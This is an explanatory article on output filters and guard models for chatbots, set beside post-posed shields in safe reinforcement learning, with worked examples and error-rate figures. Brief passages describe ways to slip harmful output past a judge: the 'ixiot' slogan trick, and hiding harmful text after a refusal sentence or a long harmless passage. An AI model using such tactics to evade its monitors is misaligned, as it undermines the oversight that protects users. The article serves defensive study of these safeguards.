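# Output filters and substitute responses for language models, compared with post-posed shields

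## What an output filter does

An output filter checks a language model's text during or after writing, and can stop or change it before it reaches the user. Most companies that run a chatbot at scale now have one, usually along with a separate check on the user's request.

*Output Rails*, NVIDIA's guide to its open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, describes a demonstration bot that answers employees' questions about an "ABC Company". An employee writes that the company slogan, "ixiot", has an error, that the "x" should be a "d", and asks for the right word. A check on the request lets it through because it contains no rude word. The model then drafts a reply saying that, according to the employee handbook, the correct spelling is "idiot". The toolkit pastes this draft into a second prompt, below a list of company rules that includes a ban on abusive language, even if just a few words, and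 asks a language model whether to block the message, yes or no. The model answers "Yes", and the employee sees only "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that."

The whole exchange took 1.89 seconds. Writing the draft took 0.94 seconds and the two checks took the rest, so checking doubled the wait.

The same guide adds a cruder filter, a list of forbidden words that includes "proprietary". When a user asks for a sentence containing that word, the model drafts a harmless one about keeping the company's proprietary information confidential. The language-model check passes the draft, but the word list blocks it, arguably by mistake, and the user sees a message saying that the bot cannot talk about proprietary technology.

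Checking only the request can miss harmful output. The slogan trick is one example, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a guard model (a trained model that labels or scores text against a safety policy), gives others. A harmless question about pesticide toxicity can draw an answer that turns, several paragraphs in, into a synthesis route. A model that reads web pages or documents may also pick up instructions that the user never wrote. In both cases the problem first appears in the output.

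### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the user's request and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, and draws one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, a paper on checking answers sentence by sentence, treat each step as a random draw, which in symbols is

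$$y_t \sim P(\text{next token} \mid x,\ y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the tokens already written and $y_t$ is the new one. The draws go on until some step $T$, at which the answer ends. The part of the answer that exists after a given token is a prefix. At step 50 of a 400-token answer, the other 350 tokens do not exist yet, and a filter that looks at step 50 has only the prefix to go on.

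A product could wait for step $T$ and then show everything. This is in fact the default in OpenAI's programming interface. But long answers take a while, and people dislike staring at an empty screen. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* recommends streaming, which means sending the text as the model generates it, as the single most effective way to make users wait less: it cuts the wait to a second or less. (The answer takes as long to finish as before. The user is reading in the meantime.)

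Streaming makes answers harder to filter. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns developers that partial answers may be more difficult to evaluate, and the moderation scores that OpenAI offers with a generated answer arrive only once the answer is complete. Lenin and colleagues give the example of the prefix "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Stopping the answer there will sometimes cut off a textbook overview, but waiting until the filter is sure will sometimes let out part of a working procedure.

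### Four things that look like a refusal

A user who does not get an answer usually cannot tell why, because at least four different events produce much the same experience. Only the last two in this table involve a check on the output.

| What happened | Did the model write anything? | What typically arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined in its own words | Yes, the refusal itself | Ordinary text |
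| An input check rejected the request | No | An error message |
| An output filter stopped a draft | Yes, part or all of an answer | A cut-off or empty answer, with a marker that it was stopped |
| An application replaced the draft | Yes, part or all of an answer | A stock message |

Developers can often tell these cases apart. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists the first three separately: standard text when the model itself refuses, an error code when the input fails a validation check, and a special stop reason when a classifier intervenes during streaming. It also advises developers to write their own friendly message for users, which is the fourth case. When a prompt is unsafe, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returns a "400 Bad Request" error, which a program then has to turn into a readable message.

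The rows can overlap. In the opening exchange, NVIDIA's toolkit both stopped the draft about the slogan and replaced it with an apology, so the exchange belongs in the last two rows. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a classifier refusal may arrive before the model has produced any output or in the middle of an answer, with the same stop reason in either case.

The chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek made the replacement of answers unusually visible. Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked DeepSeek's R1 model about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began typing out information about the massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The German broadcaster DW saw an answer to a question about Taiwan disappear seconds after the chatbot had written it. Evidently another part of the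 application, rather than the model itself, removed the answers after they had begun to appear.

Without such a lapse, outsiders have to guess whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), an audit of how chatbots handle political topics, sorts refusals into errors, canned messages and generated refusals. It attributes the first two to moderation rules outside the model and the third to the model's own training. The audit states that these attributions are assumptions. A model that has learned to refuse in a fixed phrase would also produce refusals that look canned. Documentation does not always help. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded GPT-5 requests that returned an error about limited access "for safety reasons", with a code that OpenAI's interface documentation did not list.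 It also found that DeepSeek's model refused in ordinary text when prompted in English but returned an error code when prompted in Chinese.

Anyone evaluating a filter needs to distinguish these events. If a tester sends a hundred harmful requests to a finished product and gets a hundred refusals, the output filter may have caused all of the refusals or none of them.

An answer that opens with a refusal can also mislead the filter. The model may decline in its first few words and then describe the usual procedure anyway. Lenin and colleagues label such an answer unsafe from the point where the procedure starts.

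### Judge, timing and fallback

Every output filter needs a judge, a timing, and a fallback. The judge decides whether a text breaks the rules. The timing is the moment or moments when the judge checks the text. The fallback is what the user gets in place of a rejected draft, even if it is only silence. For the slogan, the judge was a second call to a language model, made after the draft was complete, and the fallback was a fixed apology. NVIDIA uses the term "rail" for the programmed step that ties these together by running a check and determining what happens if it fails.

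*PLLuM* (2025) describes a fuller example, a filter called Guard for a family of Polish language models. Guard sits between the user and the model, so every request and every answer passes through it. Its judge is a cascade of validators (small reusable checks) from an open-source library. Its timing has two settings. Guard can wait for the entire answer and run all the checks in one pass, or it can hold back tokens until a sentence is complete, check the sentence and forward it at once if it passes. As a fallback in the whole-answer setting, Guard can return a fixed text, or it can send the model an internal prompt to repair the answer, check the new version and deliver that.

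Many published "guards" are only part of a filter. HaloGuard 2.0 supplies a score for each token and a rule for when the scores add up to a verdict. The application handles the rest, and may stop the text, replace the remainder with something safe, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of the field, defines a guardrail broadly enough to cover both parts, as an algorithm that determines "if and how" to take some enforcement action. Most research since then has focused on the "if". For the "how", the survey mentions blocking the content outright or showing the user a preset warning.

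The three choices constrain one another. A judge that runs before the answer is finished has to evaluate a prefix, and it may do this badly if it was trained on finished answers. A filter that has already released the first three sentences cannot change them without the user noticing. It can stop, continue differently, or delete text the user has already read, as DeepSeek's app did.

### How a filter goes wrong

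A filter can let through an answer that it should have stopped, or stop an answer that it should have let through. The miss rate is the share of violating outputs that get past it:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{violating outputs let through}}{\text{all violating outputs}}$$

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it blocks:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable outputs blocked}}{\text{all acceptable outputs}}$$

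A filter can bring its miss rate to zero by blocking everything, or its false-positive rate to zero by passing everything, so a miss rate quoted without a false-positive rate is of almost no use to a buyer. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output (no misses), permissive if it passes every permitted one (no false positives), and exact if it does both.

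Real guards are far from exact. On 12,347 English answers from six public test sets, the English version of HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of the harmful answers and blocked 14.3% of the harmless ones. This is a strong result by current standards. Its F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, was level with those of the best open guards that wait for the whole answer, when averaged over the six sets.

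The miss rate is measured over harmful answers and the false-positive rate over harmless ones, so similar rates can produce very different counts. On a test set in 17 languages, the multilingual version of the same guard had a miss rate of 7.5% and a false-positive rate of 6.1%. It made 1,482 false positives but only 360 misses, because only about one answer in six was harmful. Harmful answers are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic. If 10 answers in 10,000 broke the rules and both rates carried over unchanged, the filter would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly block around 600 acceptable answers. Those blocks affect people doing legitimate work. Anthropic warns developers that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-science work can set off its classifiers.

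Streaming adds two kinds of timing error. The first is more false alarms. A filter that checks an answer forty times as it grows has forty chances to raise one, so Yu and colleagues count a harmless answer as a false positive if the guard flags it at any prefix. The second is catching a violation too late. Exposure is the amount of violating text the user receives before the filter stops it, and neither of the two rates measures it. DeepSeek's deleted answers count as catches under the operator's own rule, but users had already read whole paragraphs. With HaloGuard 2.0, the exposure is whatever the model writes between the start of the harm and the moment the guard fires. Its makers advise anyone who cannot tolerate that on the most severe topics to hold back a short buffer of text before display. A filter that waits for the full answer has no exposure on the answers it catches, which is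 why OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes waiting as the safe default and streaming as "fast but less safe".

These numbers depend on who writes the requests. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model produce what its developers trained it not to produce. The "ixiot" question is a toy example. An attacker who knows about the filter will also try to shape the answer so that the judge passes it. An earlier model in the HaloGuard line missed harmful text when it came after a single sentence of refusal or a long harmless passage. A miss rate measured on ordinary test answers is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate against an attacker.

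### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The older device that output filters resemble comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of the environment and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r_{t+1}$. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. (This has nothing to do with a safety policy, which is a list of what a text may not contain.) Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

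$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An agent that learns by trial and error may make unacceptable errors along the way. For example, a car that learns to drive from rewards for speed and smoothness may run red lights before it learns to stop at them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with a separate component, called a shield, which is computed in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. A preemptive shield gives the agent only safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks each action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe.

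An output filter occupies the same position as a post-posed shield. The language model is the agent, the request and the prefix are the state, and the next token (or the whole answer) is the action. The model proposes an action, the filter checks it, and either the proposal or the fallback goes out. *FreoStream* (2026), a paper on streaming guards, already defines such a guard in similar terms, as a judgement on each token (safe or unsafe) paired with an action (continue or block). Alshiekh and colleagues want a shield that corrects an action if and only if it is unsafe, and an exact guard does the same with text. But they can prove that their shield keeps to its specification, given a sound model of the environment, and nobody has a comparable proof for a trained model that judges prose. *MENTOR* (2026), which builds a shield for language-model agents that use software tools, covers only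 the part where proof is possible, checking the agent's tool calls against formal rules and leaving what the agent writes to the user unchecked.

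## Building a post-posed shield in reinforcement learning

A post-posed shield's guarantee comes from how it is built, before the agent acts. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues developed the idea in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for reactive systems, which are programs that respond to inputs for as long as they run. Their shield attaches to any design and enforces a few critical properties while changing the design's behaviour as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted it to learning agents, computing the shield from the safety rule and a rough model of the environment.

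### The rule and the model

The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. The agent chooses each second whether the valve is open or closed. The energy needed to keep the water warm depends on the water level in a way that isn't known beforehand, so the agent has something to learn. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

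Formally, the tank is a Markov decision process $(S, s_I, A, P, R)$, which consists of the states, starting state, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of the reinforcement-learning loop. The shield uses neither $P$ nor $R$. The agent can learn about energy by trial and error while the shield enforces only the rule.

The safety specification defines which sequences of observations and actions are allowed. To count as a *safety* specification, it must be such that every forbidden sequence goes wrong at some definite point, after which no continuation can put it right. An overflow is like that. "The tank gets full sooner or later" is not, because a tank that has stayed half empty for a year might still fill up tomorrow. Alshiekh and colleagues write the tank's rule in linear temporal logic, where $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step":

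$$
\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level} > 0)\ \wedge\ G(\text{level} < 100)\\
&\wedge\ G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
&\wedge\ G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. Known algorithms turn such a formula into a safety automaton, a machine with a finite set of states $Q$ that reads one observation and one action per step. The states of the tank's automaton must record the valve's setting and how recently it changed, because a three-second rule can't be checked from a single second. Any violation sends the automaton to an error state, and $F$ is the set of all other states.

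The model of the environment is a second automaton, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It keeps only the details relevant to the rule. An observer function reduces each real state to a label, and the specification needs only three labels for the tank: below 1 litre, 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. The abstraction also includes how much the level can change in a second, rising by 0 to 2 litres with the valve open and falling by 0 to 1 litre with it closed. It must be conservative, meaning that it allows every sequence the real tank can produce, though it may also allow sequences that never happen.

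Such a model can be very coarse. In another of their experiments, a car learned to drive around a block in a world of 480 by 480 pixels, and the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

### Solving the safety game

The next step combines the two automata into a game between the system, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks observations. A state of the game is a pair $(q, q_M)$, one state from each automaton. In each round the environment picks a label $l$, the system answers with an action $a$, and both automata move on. The system wins if play never leaves the set

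$$F^g = (F \times Q_M)\ \cup\ (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)),$$

where $Q_M$ is the set of the abstraction's states and $F_M$ the part of it that the real tank is supposed to stay in. In $F \times Q_M$ the rule is unbroken. The rest of $F^g$ covers cases where the environment has done something the abstraction rules out, such as raising the level by 5 litres in a second. The system wins those outright, even if the tank overflows. This looks like cheating, but the shield only has to work in environments that match the model, and the odd-looking term is how that limit gets into the mathematics. Merging all the broken-rule states into one and all the broken-model states into another leaves the tank with a game of 602 states.

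The winning region $W$ is the set of states from which the system can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, explains how to find it by working backwards. Start with the set $D_0$ of unsafe states. Add every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system no way of staying out of the set, and repeat until the set stops growing:

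$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, g : \text{for some } l,\ \delta(g,l,a) \in D_i \text{ for every } a \,\}.$$

Here $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the state that follows $g$ when the environment picks $l$ and the system picks $a$. $W$ is the set of all states outside the final set. The overview gives the example of a delivery drone among buildings. One position is already lost, even though the drone has hit nothing yet, because the wind could blow it into a building whichever way it flies.

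For the tank, the search produces two thresholds that the rule doesn't state. Suppose the valve is closed, the tank holds 95 litres and the agent chooses to open the valve. The level could reach 97 litres after one second and 99 after two, which are both safe. But the valve has to stay open for a third second, and the level could then reach 101. Three seconds with the valve open can add 6 litres, and $93 + 6 = 99$, so the shield blocks opening the valve at any level above 93. Once the valve is closed, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. Since $4 - 3 = 1$, the shield keeps the valve of a low tank open until the level reaches 4.

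### The output rule

Once $W$ is known, the post-posed shield itself is short. When the game is in state $g$, the observation is $l$ and the agent proposes $a$, the shield outputs

$$
\lambda(g,l,a) =
\begin{cases}
a & \text{when } W \text{ contains } \delta(g,l,a),\\
a' & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $a'$ is some action, fixed in advance, that keeps the game in $W$. The shield then moves to its next state using the action that actually went out, so a correction does not throw off its count of the seconds.

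The tank has only two actions, so $a'$ is whichever one the agent did not propose. With more actions there may be many safe replacements, and the construction works with any of them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) includes a theorem that if the shield passes every action that stays in the winning region, any deterministic winning strategy can supply the replacements, and the shield will still override the agent only when necessary. The designer can therefore choose the fallback purely for how well the agent performs afterwards, which can vary a lot with the choice.

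Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, $(a^1, \dots, a^k)$, instead of a single one. The shield takes the first safe action on the list, and if none is safe, it chooses another action itself. They tested this with a robot that had to visit two coloured regions of a 15-by-9 grid while an opponent circled the middle. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe ones found the best path. Robots that proposed a single action found a worse path. Some learning algorithms can produce a full ranking with no extra work. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of the long-run return from each action in each state, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses those estimates to find the best action that the shield allows.

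A good list does not help if the shield acts too late. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a minimally interfering shield intervenes only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, so the agent may oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there and never finish its task. Their shield checks whether the agent's current plan stays safe for the next $N$ steps. If it does not, the shield simulates the outcomes with its own corrections included and steers the agent towards the best one. In grid worlds, even short look-aheads were often enough to find the optimal path. However, this shield can change an action that was still safe, which strict minimum interference forbids.

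### Rewarding an action that never happened

Suppose the agent proposes to open the valve when the tank holds 95 litres, the shield keeps the valve closed, and the agent receives a reward for that second. The agent can credit the reward to "closed", the action that was carried out, but what it should record for "open" is less obvious.

Alshiekh and colleagues offer two ways to set the reward for a rejected action. The agent can assign it a punishment, and so learn that the action is bad without the tank ever overflowing, or assign it the same reward that the replacement earned.

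The shield has to stay on after training, whether the agent was trained with the shared reward or with punishment. Under the shared reward, the agent learns that opening the valve at 95 litres is exactly as good as keeping it closed, because the shield gave both actions the same effect. Without the shield, it could open the valve and flood the tank. Punishment discourages unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of them.

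Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of recording an overridden action.

| Name | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The proposed one | What the executed action earned |
| Adaption penalty | The proposed one | The same, plus a penalty |
| Safe action | The executed one | What it earned |
| Both | Each in turn | As in the two rows above |

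They trained five learning algorithms, ten times each, to stabilise a simulated quadrotor. The adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action made learning worse when the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, probably because the agent would hardly have chosen those replacements itself. The damage was most visible in algorithms, such as the popular PPO, that assume their training data come from the agent's current policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless advises that the critic, the component that estimates how good actions are, should learn from the executed action. That advice is safer for algorithms that can learn from actions their current policy did not choose.

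Penalties also need more care than the quadrotor example suggests. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a simulated robot with different penalties for triggering the shield. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. At 0.1, the agent learned to avoid the shield above all else, and its performance on the task fell drastically.

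### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. (They write out the proofs for the preemptive version and note that the post-posed case is similar.)

Correctness follows by induction. The game starts in $W$. By the definition of $W$, whatever the environment does next, at least one action keeps the game in $W$, so the shield can always output such an action. It outputs no others, so the game never leaves $W$. No state in $W$ breaks the rule unless the environment has already behaved in a way the model rules out.

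To prove minimum interference, suppose the shield blocks an action. In the game, the environment could then have forced a violation after that action using only moves the abstraction allows. Because the rule is a safety rule, the violation would come after finitely many steps. In an environment where every move the abstraction allows has positive probability, letting the action through would therefore give a violation positive probability, however carefully the agent behaved afterwards. Such an environment is consistent with everything the shield has observed and all the information it was given, so the shield has to block the action.

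Both results depend on the abstraction. If the tank's real inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the shield would let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow within three seconds. An abstraction that is too cautious makes the shield block safe actions. If the inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, opening the valve would be safe up to 96 litres, but the shield would still block it between 93 and 96. The shield would still count as minimally interfering, because the proof measures interference against the model rather than the actual tank.

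A shield also depends on correct labels. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Judging whether a paragraph is harmful is harder than measuring a water level, and this is the main difficulty in applying these results to text.

A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges under a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. But when the agent's list contains no safe action, the shield must choose the replacement by a rule that stays the same throughout training, because changing the rule would change the environment. The agent may also need to observe the shield's state, because the same water level calls for different decisions depending on whether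 the valve has just moved.

### When some risk is unavoidable

The construction guards against everything the environment might do, however unlikely. This suits an adversarial environment but can be too restrictive when the danger comes from chance events such as wind. In one of the drone examples in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around the buildings. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% chance of a crash over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and the drone learned faster and collected more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

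When a specification allows some risk, no shield can guarantee both correctness and minimum interference. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with a small example. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a reckless action that leads to disaster and a careful one that does not, and the specification allows a 50% chance of disaster overall. An agent that is reckless only in the first room meets the specification, and so does one that is reckless only in the second. To avoid interfering with either agent, the shield must permit the reckless action in both rooms, because it observes only the room the agent is in and cannot tell the agents apart. It therefore also permits an agent that is reckless in both rooms, whose chance of disaster is 100%.

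Practical shields have to give up one of the two. A common type blocks an action if it raises the risk too much at that step. Heck and colleagues show that such local checks do not keep the total risk below any limit, since an agent can take one acceptable risk after another. They propose shields that do keep to the limit by considering the whole history of what the agent did and might have done. These can be much more permissive than a zero-risk shield, but building them may require a very large record of histories.

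### Placing the shield before the agent

A preemptive shield uses the same game and the same winning region. It differs only in the last step, where it outputs a set instead of an action:

$$\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l) = \{\, a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}.$$

With the valve closed and 95 litres in the tank, the agent receives a list with one allowed action, "closed". When the list is longer, the agent picks the action it rates highest. Nothing is overridden, so the question of how to assign rewards for overridden actions doesn't arise. Researchers usually implement the list as a mask that sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how routine this has become, with a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state and then gives the learner a yes-or-no mask at each step. Several standard algorithms, including PPO,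 have versions that accept masks.

An agent needs no information about a post-posed shield, so the shield can be added to a finished policy that nobody can retrain. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a black-box agent in the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out and should not surface early without any divers aboard. The agent worked from screen images alone. With the shield, it never broke either rule and scored about the same as without it.

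A post-posed shield can also take less computation than a mask. A mask has to check every action, so its computation grows with the number of actions, as Krasowski and colleagues note. A post-posed shield only has to check the proposed action and have one safe action ready. If a fixed controller supplies that safe action, the computation does not depend on the number of actions.

In the framework of Heck and colleagues, a post-posed shield becomes a preemptive one if it lists the choices it would leave alone. Turning a preemptive shield into a post-posed one also requires deciding what to do instead when the agent's choice is not on the list.

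### Replacing an action or moving it

For a valve with two settings, that decision is trivial. Many agents choose from a continuous range, such as a steering angle or the thrust of a rotor, and there a shield can do something gentler than replace the action. It can project it, which means moving it to the nearest safe one:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}}\ \text{dist}(a, \hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to } \hat{a} \text{ being verified safe.}$$

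If a car's agent chooses a turn of 30 degrees and anything up to 20 is safe, projection picks the closest safe turn, which is 20 degrees. Replacement might substitute a 5-degree turn or a full stop. Projection seems better at preserving the agent's intended action, but it needs a meaningful distance between actions, which discrete action sets often lack.

Projection also did worse than replacement when Krasowski and colleagues compared the two. Replacement with a randomly chosen safe action earned more reward on the quadrotor task, averaged over the five algorithms, and needed far fewer interventions. Both methods, like masking, always kept the quadrotor in its safe states. Projection puts the agent on the border of what is safe, where the next step tends to offer fewer safe actions, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave it with almost none. Small rounding errors also made the optimisation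 problem unsolvable at times, so the shield still needed a backup controller. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineers already have a suitable formulation for it. However, they tested only two fairly simple control tasks and say that results might differ on harder ones.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, identify another problem they call action aliasing, in which projection maps many different unsafe actions to the same safe one. Requests for 21 degrees and for 90 would both become 20 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward that 21 was much closer to being safe. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Aliasing initially did more harm to agents that learned with the projection built into their own policy than to those that treated it as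 part of the environment, but with remedies of this sort the first group matched or beat the second.

### Keeping a safe action available

A shield that has no safe action to substitute can only detect the unsafe one. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2024) compares several designs on this point. If/else conditions can reject an unsafe action but can replace it only with a preset default, which is not always available. A general-purpose solver can search for a safe action when one is needed, but it cannot guarantee that one exists. Neither design guarantees realizability, the property that in every state that can come up, some action satisfies the specification.

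When the number of states is finite, the safety game ensures that the shield always has a safe action available, because $W$ excludes any state with no safe way onward. Kim and colleagues ensure the same for continuous states and actions, and for stateful shields, whose verdicts depend on earlier events as well as the present state. They check realizability before the shield is used. They still consider it an open problem to find the safe alternative quickly enough for real-time control.

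If the check fails, no shield exists for that specification, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests relaxing the requirements where possible. A system may also end up outside the winning region during use, for instance because the model was wrong. It then needs a separate emergency rule, such as braking, landing, or taking the least risky action available.

Computing the winning region is quick for toy problems. Alshiekh and colleagues needed at most two seconds for each of the grids, the car and the tank. The search time is proportional to the size of the game, but the game grows very quickly as the designer adds variables that matter for safety, and Krasowski and colleagues consider the method usable only for small discrete state spaces. Leaving out irrelevant features helps a great deal. The ACM overview reports shields for environments with billions of states, but adds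 that real applications may need far more.

Shields for robots often avoid computing the full winning region. In Thumm and colleagues' method, the robot keeps a verified plan for coming to a complete stop. Before each step, the shield checks whether the robot could take the intended step and then still stop without hitting anything. If so, the robot takes the step; otherwise, it carries out the last stopping plan that passed the check. By induction, the robot is always safe, as long as standing still counts as safe.

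## Choosing the judge and setting its threshold

An output filter has no gauge to read, as the water tank's shield does, so a judge has to label the text. The judge may be anything from a one-line pattern to a model as large as the one that wrote the answer. For a finished answer, the choice depends mostly on what kind of rule the judge has to apply. (Judges for unfinished answers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and probes that read a model's internal activations, need training of their own.)

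### Rules a program can check exactly

Some rules concern only the form of a reply. For example, it must parse as JSON, stay under 2,000 characters, or contain no sixteen-digit number that passes the checksum for bank cards. A short program can check such rules almost instantly and gives the same verdict every time, so the filter can apply them as reliably as the tank's shield applies its own rule. But these rules usually only approximate what the operator cares about. The card rule blocks a dummy number in a programming tutorial and misses a real one that the model has spelled out in words.

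Pattern matching also can't detect meaning. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark for models that moderate content, gives the example "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". The sentence contains no slur or profanity, so a word list would pass it.

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's filter of the same name, which combines pattern-like checks with trained models. Its extractors return each piece of personal information with one of 13 types. Its comparison detectors look for passages that match proprietary documents, which can reveal a leak or a copyright problem, and its classifiers label whole sentences or paragraphs. These all run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one. A separate policy manager then selects an action based on the findings, such as masking a phone number.

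### Guard models with a fixed list of harms

Meta released the first widely copied guard model in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) observe that existing moderation tools did not distinguish a user's text from an assistant's, although users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge either kind of text.

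Llama Guard's input specifies which side of the conversation to judge, describes each category of harm, includes the conversation, and sets the format of the verdict. In an example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant replies "Go to the zoo, steal one." The question is safe, but the reply falls under the category for criminal planning, so Llama Guard outputs "unsafe" and, on a second line, the category's code. Because "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, the probability of the first token also serves as a score.

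The guard's training data came from 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house red team labelled under six categories. The categories are uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. To make the guard follow the list of categories in its input, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that a text violated and changed the label to "safe". An operator can therefore switch a category off by leaving it out of the list. Adding a new category also works to some extent, but the guard has not been trained on it.

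Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and has a middle label, "controversial", which the operator can treat as either safe or unsafe. NVIDIA, Google, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI have also published guards.

A guard with fixed categories is weakest at the edges of those categories. Hu ran four open guards on six public benchmarks and found that Google's ShieldGemma, which covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items, while Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. These misses partly reflect different definitions of harm rather than poor classification, since ShieldGemma wasn't trained to catch some of what the benchmarks count as harmful. An operator whose rules resemble the benchmarks' would still need those items caught.

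### Guard models that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier infers its policy from thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained when the policy changes. A newer kind of guard takes the written policy as part of its input. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters that the French company Mistral announced in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

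Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, gives a complete example input. The operator writes or fills in every field except the fixed instruction.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | Judge whether the document meets the requirements in the other fields, and answer only "yes" or "no" |
| Instruct | The guard is "a strict safety moderator reviewing potentially harmful content" and should have a low tolerance |
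| Query | "Does this content promote physical violence?" |
| Document | The user's question, "How can I hurt someone without being caught?", followed by the assistant's draft, which starts "Sure, I can help with that" |
| Output | One token, "yes" or "no" |

"Yes" means that the text breaks the rule. The filter reads the log-probabilities $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ that the model assigns to the two words and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

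$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.06, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is $0.90 / 0.96 \approx 0.94$. By default, anything above 0.5 counts as a violation. Mistral recommends asking one question per call. An operator with many rules can instead list the categories in the "Instruct" field and ask whether the content is unsafe, but the answer won't show which rule the content broke.

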